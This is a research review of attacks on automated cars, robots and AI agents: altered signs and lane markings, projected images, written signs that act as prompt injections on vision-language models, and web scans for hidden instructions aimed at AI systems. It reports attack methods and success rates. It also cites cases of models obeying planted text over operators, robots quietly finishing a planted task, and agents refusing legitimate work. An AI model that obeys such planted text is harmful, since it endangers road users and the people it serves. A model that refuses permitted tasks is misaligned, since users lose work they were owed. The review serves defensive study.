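For a fleet, which cars an attack works on matters more than its average success rate. In the study by Wang and colleagues, no altered sign affected more than one of the car models that read that type of sign. When an alteration worked on a model, it worked in every run. This suggests that the error correlation from the first section is close to 1 among cars of the same model and much lower between models. The evidence for the lower correlation between models is limited, however, because only two of the cars read stop signs and only three read speed limits.

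The number of cars that misread an altered sign depends mainly on the market share of the vulnerable system. US buyers bought about 15.6 million new vehicles in 2023, and the five candidate brands' shares ranged from about 2% for Mazda to about 12% for Toyota. If every car of C2's brand used the same stop-sign function, an alteration that fooled C2 would affect between 2% and 12% of the cars sold that year. If 1,000 of those cars passed the sign every hour, 20 to 120 of them would misread it. Drivers of the other cars would see nothing unusual on their dashboards, which could delay discovery of the problem.

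Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate seems too high. It includes every car sold by the five candidate brands, but the team tested one model from each of four brands. Models from the same brand may have different cameras or software, and a brand can change either from one year to the next.

A weakness in one supplier's system could affect cars from many makers. At the time of McAfee's test, more than 40 million vehicles of various brands had Mobileye cameras. The camera version also mattered, since the 2016 cars misread the sign and the 2020 car did not. Mobileye said that its more recent versions dealt with the problem, but neither Mobileye nor Tesla had announced any plan to fix the older system. Many of the older cameras were still in use, and McAfee expected the newest ones to take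 a long time to become common. If only new hardware can remove a weakness, cars with the old hardware remain exposed until they are replaced.

How much harm a misread sign causes depends on what the car does with the reading. In both recent studies, researchers tested driver-assistance cars with a person at the wheel and looked only at the display. If the dashboard fails to show a stop sign, this does no harm as long as the driver sees the real one. A misreading is more serious if the car acts on it by itself, as the 2016 Tesla did when it started to accelerate. Comparing the camera's reading with a map could give some protection, but of the 13 leading brands that Wang and colleagues found to offer sign recognition, 12 mention only the camera on their websites and in their manuals.

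None of these tests involved a robotaxi, so they say little about the vehicles that stalled in San Francisco.

### Lane markings

A lane-centring system steers by the markings it detects, whereas a car that misreads a speed limit may do nothing. In March 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* reported that stickers on the road had made a Tesla on Autopilot move into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so.

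Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, raised a different objection, that the test took place on a road surface without lane lines, where lane-centring systems are not meant to operate. They set out to test whether an altered surface could also mislead such a system on a properly marked road, and do so before a driver had time to react. They used an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds.

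A single misread camera frame moves a car travelling at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, because the software limits how far the steering can change at each step. A typical car has to drift about 735 millimetres to leave its lane on a motorway, so the error must persist over many frames, even though the view changes as the car drifts.

Sato and colleagues tested this on OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can install in many ordinary cars. They used recordings of real drives to calculate what the software would do in 80 scenarios. The car would have left its lane within the time limit in at least 97.5% of cases, taking no more than 0.9 seconds on average. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming lorry every time.

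These results undermine Tesla's reply, since a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react cannot correct an error that takes the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds. A driverless car would have nobody to correct it. But the study did not test a real car on an altered road. Instead, the researchers fed the attack's steering commands directly to a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. These trials did not test whether a real camera on an altered road would lead to the same steering.

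Researchers do not appear to have published a test from 2025 or 2026 that altered lane markings in front of a production car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) used research vehicles. It also gives a reason to be careful with results from a single component. In an earlier study, attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects could still have no effect on the complete driving system, which includes tracking, planning and control.

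Lane detection can also fail without an attacker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, simulated 14 kinds of misleading but natural features, such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks. These reduced the accuracy of lane-detection models by 5.27% on average, and shadows reduced it the most, by 7.20%. Although these declines are modest, OpenPilot made wrong decisions that led to crashes when it drove through such scenes in the simulator. Natural features can also be shared cues, since a shadow that falls across the same bend every sunny afternoon is there for every car that passes at that hour.

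### Projected images and flashing lights

Some researchers have misled cars without altering a sign or the road. In *MobilBye* (2019), a projected speed-limit sign caused a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance device fitted to a Renault, to show a limit of 90 km/h on a city road where the limit was 30. The device had some protection against absurd values. In a separate test with 21 incorrect limits, it ignored 15 and converted most of the others to round numbers, so that 88 became 80. But 90 km/h is an ordinary limit, so this kind of filter cannot detect that it is wrong for a particular street.

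In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues found that a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630 treated flat images as real objects, even when the images appeared for only a few milliseconds. The Tesla result held across two generations of hardware. According to the first version of the study, such images could make driver-assistance systems brake, steer into the oncoming lane or announce road signs that did not exist. The images can vanish before a person has had a proper look at them, which is an extreme form of the advantage of false signs. The researchers also built a model that recognises such images from an object's context, surface and reflected light. It scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These experiments are more than six years old and do not show how current cars would respond.

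A more recent study looked at the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, which mislead cameras without anyone intending it. US investigators had examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They named driver distraction as a primary cause, but the technical causes remained unclear. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) recorded a car with and without such lights, using cameras from seven commercial driver-assistance systems, and ran four widely used object detectors on the footage. In the recording from a Tesla Model 3, the detectors identified the car with more than 90% confidence while the lights were off. With the lights flashing, the confidence of three of them repeatedly dropped below 40%, low enough for a system to miss the car.

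Feldman and colleagues used cameras from commercial products with non-commercial detectors, and they say that the Tesla crashes may have had different causes. The US road safety agency replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to emergency lights. Tesla said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside the scope of its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. As in its 2019 reply to Keen Lab, Tesla treated a change to the road as something other than a flaw in the car.

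### Malicious use on public roads

There seems to be no documented case of anyone maliciously altering a road sign or lane marking to mislead automated cars on a public road. In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that such attacks had not yet occurred outside research, because an attacker has to be at the scene and could be identified. That explanation is plausible, but the lack of cases is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried, since a driver who stops at a stop sign that the car failed to display has nothing to report.

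People have also deliberately misused traffic cones. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in Denver in the autumn of 2026, a man repeatedly stopped Waymo's driverless taxis with his own car, trapped them with cones and threw eggs at them. The method requires no knowledge of machine learning. The cars read the cones correctly, and their software treats cones as marking an area they must not enter. But the man has to be there each time and can trap only the cars in front of him, so the effort grows with the number of cars. Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000. According to Tangermann, the district attorney's office brought no charges because it had found no damage, but it was still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to make him stop.

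## Written signs that vision-language models obey

A written sign, like the traffic cones in Denver, can cause trouble for a car or robot even when the machine reads it correctly. This can happen if the machine uses a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such a model can read almost any words in front of the camera, not just a fixed set of signs. That helps when a road crew puts up an unusual sign, but it also means anyone can print a sign that the model may treat as an instruction.

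An altered sign can only make an ordinary detector miss a sign, confuse it with another or detect one that isn't there. The meaning of written text can also mislead models that link pictures with words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP, an early model of this type, name the object after the label. In a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models, accuracy dropped by an average of 26% when pictures contained misleading text.

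In those tests, the models only misnamed things. A vision-language model that plans a robot's next move processes text in the scene together with the operator's command, so a sign can act as an indirect prompt injection, just as text on a web page can. The model can read the sign correctly, recognise everything else in view and still choose a dangerous action.

### The CHAI experiments

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether false signs could change the decisions of systems that rely on such models. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, and gave them four tasks:

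- **Drone landing:** the model chooses between an empty rooftop and a crowded one. The false sign is on the crowded roof.
- **Driving:** the model answers questions about pictures from six cameras around a car and then picks a manoeuvre. The false sign calls for a different one, such as driving on while people are crossing.
- **Aerial tracking:** a drone looks for a particular police car, and the false text is on a civilian car.
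- **A small robotic vehicle:** a second vehicle blocks the way, so the right decision is to stop. The researchers put a printed sign either on the obstacle or to one side.

The drone pictures came from simulators. For the driving task, the researchers inserted signs digitally into photographs of real streets. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, and they also counted how often it gave that answer without a sign:

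| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, false sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, false sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Driving | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Small vehicle, sign on obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

*CHAI* gives a top attack success rate of 95.5% for tracking in its introduction, but the highest rate in its detailed results is 92.5%. With GPT-4o, the signs caused nearly all the wrong decisions. InternVL often made the wrong decision even without a false sign, so in the driving task the sign raised its rate of wrong decisions by only about 25 percentage points.

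In one test with the small vehicle, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended doing so because the sign suggested it was safe. The model had recognised the obstacle, so a better object detector would not have helped.

Burbano and colleagues also tried an older kind of attack in the landing task, a printed pattern without words. A pattern that covered 5.5% of the picture raised the rate of wrong landings only from 0% to 10%. They ran this test on a third model, LLaVA, so the result is not directly comparable with those for the written signs, but it suggests that the signs exploit a different weakness.

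For a fleet, the most important result is that the same sign worked from many points of view. Passing cars see a sign from different distances and angles, and an attacker cannot know which pictures their cameras will take. On pictures that the researchers had not used to prepare the signs, the success rates with GPT-4o were 71% for landing, 82% for driving and 91% for tracking, almost the same as before. With InternVL they were between 51% and 67%. A sign prepared for a single view of the rooftops worked 84% of the time on that view but only 48% of the time on new ones. Fleet designers therefore cannot count on variation between camera views to make a fleet's errors independent.

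Burbano and colleagues summarise these results as "average transferability above 70%". That is true of GPT-4o, but the average over both models is 69%. "Transferability" here means success on new pictures, not on a different model. They report no test of a sign made for GPT-4o on InternVL, or the reverse, so *CHAI* is evidence that cars running the same model could fail together, but not that cars running different models would.

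Most of the scores are for single pictures, but a moving vehicle makes a new decision every moment. Burbano and colleagues tested a whole approach only for the drone, in a simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the safe roof. With one, it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs. No one yet knows how often a car would carry out a false instruction over a whole approach.

Burbano and colleagues also gave the attacker an advantage by assuming that the attacker could query the model beforehand and knew the instructions its developer had given it. Simply holding up an order was not enough, and two such signs in their examples failed. Both models date from 2024 and had no special training for driving. Burbano and colleagues doubt that such training alone would remove the weakness, but they did not test this.

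### Legitimate and false signs

Ignoring all written instructions in the scene would not work as a defence, because a car has to obey "Road Closed" boards and flaggers, the road workers who direct traffic with hand-held signs. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem *trust boundary confusion*. A trust boundary separates commands from outside data, and language models lack one. A road sign is outside data, yet it can rightly override the passenger's instruction to drive on.

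Chang and colleagues classify text by what would happen if the system followed it, because the wording alone does not show whether a sign is helpful or misleading. In their example, a sign that tells drivers to turn right may lead them around a roadblock, to a car park they do not need or over a cliff. Helpful text leads to a safe plan, even if that plan departs from the user's instruction. Misleading text diverts the system from its task without good reason or makes it do something unsafe.

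One study tested seven models on 250 image-editing cases and 100 household robot cases. Each case paired a user's instruction with a picture containing helpful or misleading text. A program checked whether the model's plan was closer to what the user wanted or to following the text.

Most of the models could read the text well but seldom used it in their plans. In one comparison, GPT-4o followed 65% of the helpful texts and 8% of the misleading ones, while GPT-5 followed 3.7% and 0%. GPT-5 therefore has a perfect score on attack success, the usual measure, but it also ignored nearly every legitimate warning, and a car that did the same would drive past the "Road Closed" board.

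Filtering has the same drawback. When Chang and colleagues had a filter remove embedded instructions from the pictures, GPT-4o followed none of the misleading texts, but none of the helpful ones either. Their remedy calls the model three times. The first call only lists the text and symbols in the picture. The second compares these with the user's instruction and classifies them as a legitimate constraint or a distraction. The third makes the plan, following the sign or the user accordingly.

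They also tried the reading and judging steps separately. Averaged over the seven models, their results are:

| Added steps | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 19% |
| Reading only | 12.4% | 25% |
| Judging only | 2.3% | 34% |
| Reading and judging | 1.1% | 88% |

Models became more vulnerable when they got better at reading text but not at judging whether to follow it. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from following 5.5% of misleading texts to following 36%. The full remedy reduced how often models followed misleading text, which was already rare, and led to a much larger increase in how often they followed legitimate text. In the wider evaluation, which covered image editing and robot tasks, models with the full remedy followed 2.46% of misleading texts on average, and most followed more than 95% of helpful ones.

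The figures in the table are weaker evidence about roads than the study's title suggests, because they appear to come from the image-editing cases, where the helpful text was a copyright notice or a request not to alter the picture. For driving, Chang and colleagues show two edited street scenes. The unprotected model ignored a "Road Closed" sign in one and obeyed a billboard in the other, and the remedy corrected both decisions. They also used a real robot arm, which ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint until they added the remedy. These demonstrations are useful, but they do not give a success rate. Three calls also take longer than one, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the delay could be a problem for a moving car.

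A more basic difficulty is that the judging step can use only what the sign says and how well it fits the scene. It can fairly easily reject a billboard that has nothing to do with the road, but a false closure board on an ordinary street may look exactly like a real one, and the picture does not show who put it there.

Burbano and colleagues considered having the system accept instructions only from people it can authenticate. They concluded that this could work in a home, where a smart speaker can learn who lives there, but not on a public street, where a car has to obey flaggers it has never encountered. They want the system to judge whether an instruction suits its situation and task. Their results show that current models are far from doing this. GPT-4o, for example, stopped correctly at a real stop sign but chose to turn left once the researchers added a false sign nearby.

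One possible rule is to obey a sign only if it makes the car more cautious. This would protect an individual car better than it would protect a city with a large fleet. It would have kept the small vehicle from driving into the obstacle, but a false closure would still stop or divert every car that read it. During the blackout in San Francisco, even cautious stops did harm when hundreds of cars made them at once.

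Text may also disrupt a model without giving it any instructions. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in the scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long. A filter that looks for instructions could easily miss such text.

### Printed notes beside a robot arm

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested the same 20 misleading notes on three models. The task was to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. The researchers printed the notes, placed each one on the table and photographed the scene from above. The models then planned the robot's next action from the photographs, but no robot carried out the actions.

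The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never caused the wrong action. The five notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked on any model, while some that looked like official instructions worked every time under certain conditions. Real safety signs also give official instructions, so a system cannot simply distrust every note that appears to.

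False notes misled the robot more often when the operator spelled out the full sorting rule instead of just naming a basket. The attack's success rate rose from 19% to 32% with GPT-4o and from 21% to 41% with Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest this happened because the false note had an explicit rule to replace.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models gave the note priority over the operator and were not confused about what they saw. Qwen seems to have been both less likely to mention the notes and better at rejecting them. It explicitly rejected a note in about 345 trials and obeyed one in 90, so it complied in about 21% of the trials in which it mentioned a note, compared with about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues argue that Qwen resisted mainly because it paid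 little attention to the notes, but their counts contradict their further claim that it complied whenever it mentioned one.

Only two of the 20 notes worked at substantial rates on all three models, with average success rates of 80% and 67%. The success of others depended heavily on the model. Under two of the three commands, one note succeeded every time with Gemini and never with GPT-4o or Qwen. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) also reports that models vary substantially in how vulnerable they are to text in images. Using a mix of models would therefore have limited the damage from most of these notes, but not all.

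Simple defences worked well in this setting. Warning the model to ignore text in the scene reduced the attack's success rate to 6.7% with GPT-4o, 0.3% with Gemini and zero with Qwen. Having the model check its plan in a separate call reduced it to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero. Covering all text before the model saw the picture stopped every attack. None of these measures made the robot worse at sorting fruit, which requires no reading. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the measures could interfere with jobs such as finding a warehouse shelf or checking a medicine label. Covering all text would also hide the "Road Closed" board from a car.

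### Robots that share a planner

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) found that a sign seen by one robot could also affect another that had not seen it, if both relied on the same planner. In their simulated kitchen, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, chose the actions for all the robots in a single call. The robots were supposed to put food in the fridge, and the planted text was an instruction to break a mug and an egg.

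The researchers inserted the text directly into the list of things a robot had observed, as though a camera had read it from a notice. They call their success rates an upper bound because a real camera would sometimes miss or misread the words.

When only the first of two robots had the text, the second robot acted on it in all five runs. In a later repeat, it did so in three of five. With three robots, text given to the first affected each of the others in three of five runs. Text given to the last robot never affected the robots listed before it.

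Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the robots in the prompt, saying that the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reaches the second robot's text. This explanation cannot be right as stated, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its answer. The pattern was consistent, but its cause remains unclear because the tests used only one model and five runs each.

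The planted task did not always interfere with the real one. In 13 of the 30 runs with planted text and more than one robot, the team put away all the food and also completed the planted task. An operator who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would not have noticed that the robots had done anything else.

In the standard test, using a separate call for each robot stopped the effect from spreading, although the robot that received the text still acted on it. But the robots still shared a memory, and in a further test designed to get past the separation, planted text entered that memory in all five runs. The second robot acted on the text in one of those runs.

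If a central planner combines what all the robots in a fleet see, a sign may affect the whole fleet even when only one robot sees it. Cars that plan separately would not spread an instruction this way, but a shared map or memory could still pass a false report from one car to the rest.

### Vehicles and devices in everyday use

None of these studies tested a production vehicle or reported a case of malicious use. In 2024, however, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto began offering a driver-assistance system that includes a vision-language model, and Waymo said in 2025 that such a model was part of the AI behind its cars. Using one does not by itself make these cars vulnerable to false written signs. A model that only helps to describe an unusual scene is much less exposed than one whose answer directly determines a manoeuvre. Maps, other sensors and fixed safety rules may also override a bad suggestion.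 The rates from *CHAI* therefore cannot be used as estimates for cars on the road.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) considers an attacker who plants text for wearable devices with cameras to read. The attacker knows what kind of place a wearer will be in but not what the wearer will ask, so the text has to work for many likely questions, much as a false road sign has to work from many camera angles.

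## Hidden instructions on the open web: what large scans have found

Researchers can search the web for planted instructions because public archives hold copies of billions of pages. Several teams did so in 2026. They found that such instructions exist but are rare and mostly crude, and that many come from website owners who want AI systems to leave their pages alone.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

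The most detailed count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, revised in November). The researchers' main source was the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions and checked the matches by hand, except for those in HTTP headers, which they accepted by rule. HTTP headers are lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display.

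To collect more examples, they also ran targeted searches on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers and devices connected to the internet. The three sources together yielded 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

Only the Common Crawl data can be used to estimate how common the practice is, because the other two searches targeted it. That data contained 12,075 instances on about 9,680 pages across 285 hosts. About one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 were affected. The targeted searches added a fifth of the instances but at least 1,757 of the 2,042 hosts.

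*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports a rate of roughly 13 instances per million web pages. This is all 15,387 instances, including those found through targeted searches, divided by 1.2 billion pages. Without the targeted searches, the rate is 10 per million.

Even the corrected rate is a poor guide to how many people plant instructions, because the 285 hosts averaged 42 instances each. Across all three sources, 68% of hosts had only one instance, while 16 had more than 100. The host count is a better measure of how widespread the practice is, since one owner can add many pages to the page count by putting the same line on every page of a site.

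The wording is also repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped instructions that differed only in a few words and found 363 templates, of which 54 account for 95% of all instances. The most common one appears 3,504 times on 2,722 pages, while 144 templates appear only once. Some of this repetition is expected, because searching for known phrases finds text that resembles them. Repeated wording still matters for a fleet, because a model that follows a template on one page may well follow it on others. The repetition also gives defenders a small set of patterns to start with.

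### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by apparent aim. An instance can have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387:

| Aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
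| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive text consists of requests for nonsense, such as random characters or endless repetition. Another 157 instances contain commands that would delete files or databases if a system ran them. Only 13 instances, fewer than one in a thousand, are attempts to steal data. Nine of those target only the instructions that the system's developer gave it, and the other four target secrets such as access keys.

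The people who plant these texts are often site owners defending their sites rather than attackers. More than 78% of the instances were in the site's own content rather than in material from a third-party platform or a visitor. Many owners want to keep away *scrapers*, which are programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Some texts forbid the reuse of a person's biography or of copyrighted work. Others test for automated entries. For example, a form might contain a request, hidden from human applicants, that any AI filling it in include a particular word. A smaller group are honeypots, which ask the AI to visit a special address and so reveal itself.

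Job candidates and employers both use hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instances meant to make screening software favour a candidate, and employers plant text in application forms to catch candidates who let an AI apply for them.

The share of instances with a defensive aim is between 27% and 47%, depending on how far the second and third rows of the table overlap. Khodayari and colleagues count disruption as offensive, which probably makes the web look more hostile than it is. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive text and 1,795 had text to protect data, so at least 1,617 had both. On those hosts, the request for nonsense may simply be a blunter way to deter scrapers.

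Hidden text can do harm even when its author's motive is benign. If a page's owner hides text out of annoyance with scrapers, someone who asks an assistant to summarise the page may get a spoiled answer. Nakibly and Babo therefore count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, whoever wrote it. In one of their examples, the lead developer of a software project hid text in the project's own introductory file telling visiting AI systems to buy a cryptocurrency token.

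### Text that people do not see

About 70% of the 15,387 instances were in places browsers never display, such as headers, programmers' comments and data meant for search engines. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. Khodayari and colleagues opened those pages in a browser in January 2026 and classified 2,703 of these instances as hidden and 236 as visible. Most of the rest had disappeared. In total, nearly 88% of the 15,387 instances were invisible to a human reader.

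The figure of 2,703 may be somewhat too high. The researchers most often classified text as hidden because its contrast ratio with the background was below 4.5, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text. Text just below that ratio is harder to read, but most people can still see it. The researchers also counted text outside the visible part of the window, some of which readers might reach by scrolling. The 70% figure does not depend on these choices.

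Invisibility is also weak evidence of bad intent. A header is a normal place to put a message for a machine, and a site owner addressing crawlers has no reason to show the message to readers. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million items on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, for text that the site does not display but an AI agent would receive. The items were mostly bug reports and proposed changes. They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI, about 16 per million items, and only 43 of these were attacks.

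Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, for example to stop two agents from working on the same task. Another 345 were defensive. Most of those told agents to leave a certain part of a form to a human, or asked them to identify themselves, rather than trying to catch anyone. The remaining 374 steered what an agent wrote, often by setting the language of its comments.

### How often models obey

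To test whether the planted instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct instructions at random and took one page containing each. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs, and read each answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction. The formats were plain text with the markup removed; the page's full HTML source; the raw response, which adds the headers to that source; and a snapshot, which is a structured description of the page as a browser displays it.

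| Format | Instruction followed | Run failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text had the highest rate, following the instructions in about 24 of 300 runs (8%). Larger models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the instructions in plain text. Because the 8% covers only small models, the plain-text average of 3.9% is the fair figure to compare with the structured formats.

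Structure probably helps because it shows the model where a sentence came from. In the source code, a planted instruction may sit inside a comment or in an element that the page's styling hides, and a model can take this as a sign that the sentence is not part of the article. Extracting plain text removes those signs. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, demonstrated this with a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions for AI assistants. The extractor dropped two of them, one in a comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the model with nothing to distinguish them from the rest of the page's text.

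Part of the difference arises because HTML and raw responses are long, and many runs failed when the page exceeded the amount of text the model could take in. These failures are not evidence that the models resisted the instructions. Excluding the failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, but this correction is incomplete because the small models failed most often and were also the most likely to obey.

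The snapshot is therefore the best comparison, with few failures and less than a third of the plain-text rate. But its rate may be lower because a description of the displayed page can omit text that the browser hides, so the model never receives the instruction. That would still be a useful protection, but it would not show that models make good use of structural clues. Khodayari and colleagues did not remove the clues one at a time, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

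A model can also warn about a planted instruction and still follow it, as happened in six runs. The two commercial models of undisclosed size, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed out the planted text in 25% of runs, compared with 5% for the small models.

These rates do not apply directly to deployed agents. The models had to write a single summary and had no tools, so the worst outcome was a bad summary. Each distinct instruction was counted once, no matter how many pages it appeared on, so the 3.9% is not the share of instances on the web that would succeed.

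Tests closer to real use give mixed results. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models acting as the targeted agents, with imitation tools that did nothing. Four models never carried out an attack. The fifth, a small, fast OpenAI model, at least partly carried out eight (19%). When the researchers removed the hidden comments first, none succeeded. Small, fast models are a natural choice for an agent that reads every new bug report, so the most vulnerable model in the test may be typical of those used in the agents that read the most outside text.

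Some of the stronger models resisted the hidden instructions but also left the legitimate task undone on some items. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned none for 16. They still refused six and four of the items, respectively, after the hidden text was removed, so the visible text caused some of the refusals. A company that counted only obeyed instructions would give these models a perfect score, even though planted text had stopped some of their work.

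### Google's scan

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (23 April 2026) reported on a similar search, also of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google first looked for common phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the rest of the page, and finally had people review the results.

The hidden instructions Google found included pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, and attempts to keep AI agents out. One site tried to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Others were meant to help readers by having an AI assistant add context to its summary. A small number aimed to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were crude and looked mostly like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

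Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the cases are as concentrated as in the study by Khodayari and colleagues, a single site that copied one line onto all its pages could account for much of the increase. The rise is a reason to repeat the scan, but it is weak evidence of a trend.

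Hidden text addressed to AI can become more common without a rise in attacks, as it did on GitHub. Its rate there more than doubled between June and September 2026, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new items, but nearly all the growth came from projects leaving notes for their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 11 of them posted by a single account, and then 5, 8 and 4 in the following months.

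The security company Forcepoint also looked for planted instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint took the use of the same templates on several domains as a sign of organised tools. Site owners copying lines that amused them would explain it just as well. Some use is criminal, however. In July 2026 Zscaler reported sites that tried to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

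### The October scan of HTTP headers

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, October 2026) reports a scan of only the headers from 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security products for AI agents. The scan found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers were harmless pointers, for instance to a file that describes the site for AI readers. Only 30 sites tried to give an AI orders, and 22 of those attempts were pranks.

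This looks very different from the study by Khodayari and colleagues, in which headers carried 51% of all instances and were present on about 1,640 hosts. Most of the gap comes from that study's targeted searches of Censys and Shodan. Its Common Crawl part found only 285 affected hosts in all, so at least 1,355 of the 1,640 must have come from the targeted searches. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) warns that the 51% describes the combined collection. The share across the whole web may be quite different. Andrews's 30 sites come from a tenth of a crawl, so a full scan by her method would find between 30 and 300, which is compatible with the 285.

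The rule for accepting headers may also have mattered. Andrews found that checking header names alone would have wrongly flagged 910 sites. Khodayari and colleagues also searched for phrases, so their error is probably much smaller, but nobody has checked their header matches one by one.

Andrews also tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They detected her test headers during everyday tasks but did not act on them. When the user asked them to follow the site's directions, they followed the headers in seven of nine runs. Nine runs are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that an innocent phrase in a request can lead a model to treat a stranger's text as the user's instructions.

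### Why the counts differ

All the web scans depended on knowing in advance what to look for. A phrase list misses unusually worded instructions and text inside images, and a list of English phrases also misses most instructions in other languages. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their total as a lower bound.

Phrase lists also produce many false matches. The usual phrases appear in research papers, security blogs and lessons about these attacks, and Google found that most of its initial matches were harmless pages of this kind. The problem is worse on GitHub, where programmers often discuss such attacks. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub items for 3,721 phrases. After they removed text from AI review tools and project owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false. These included 53 cases of ordinary English that happened to contain a listed phrase and 29 security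 reports or discussions that quoted an attack.

They therefore searched for hidden text instead, whatever it said. Of the 142.7 million items, 4.9 million contained hidden text, most of it unrelated to AI. Language models reduced these to 13,141 candidates, but 60% of the candidates consisted entirely of standard text that GitHub had copied from a project's own forms. The models were particularly bad at recognising attacks. Among the remaining candidates, they had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but human reviewers agreed with only 32 of these labels and found 11 attacks that the models had put in another category. Relying on the models alone would have overstated the number of attacks by a factor of more than 20. This method cannot find instructions in visible text, so the GitHub count is also a lower bound.

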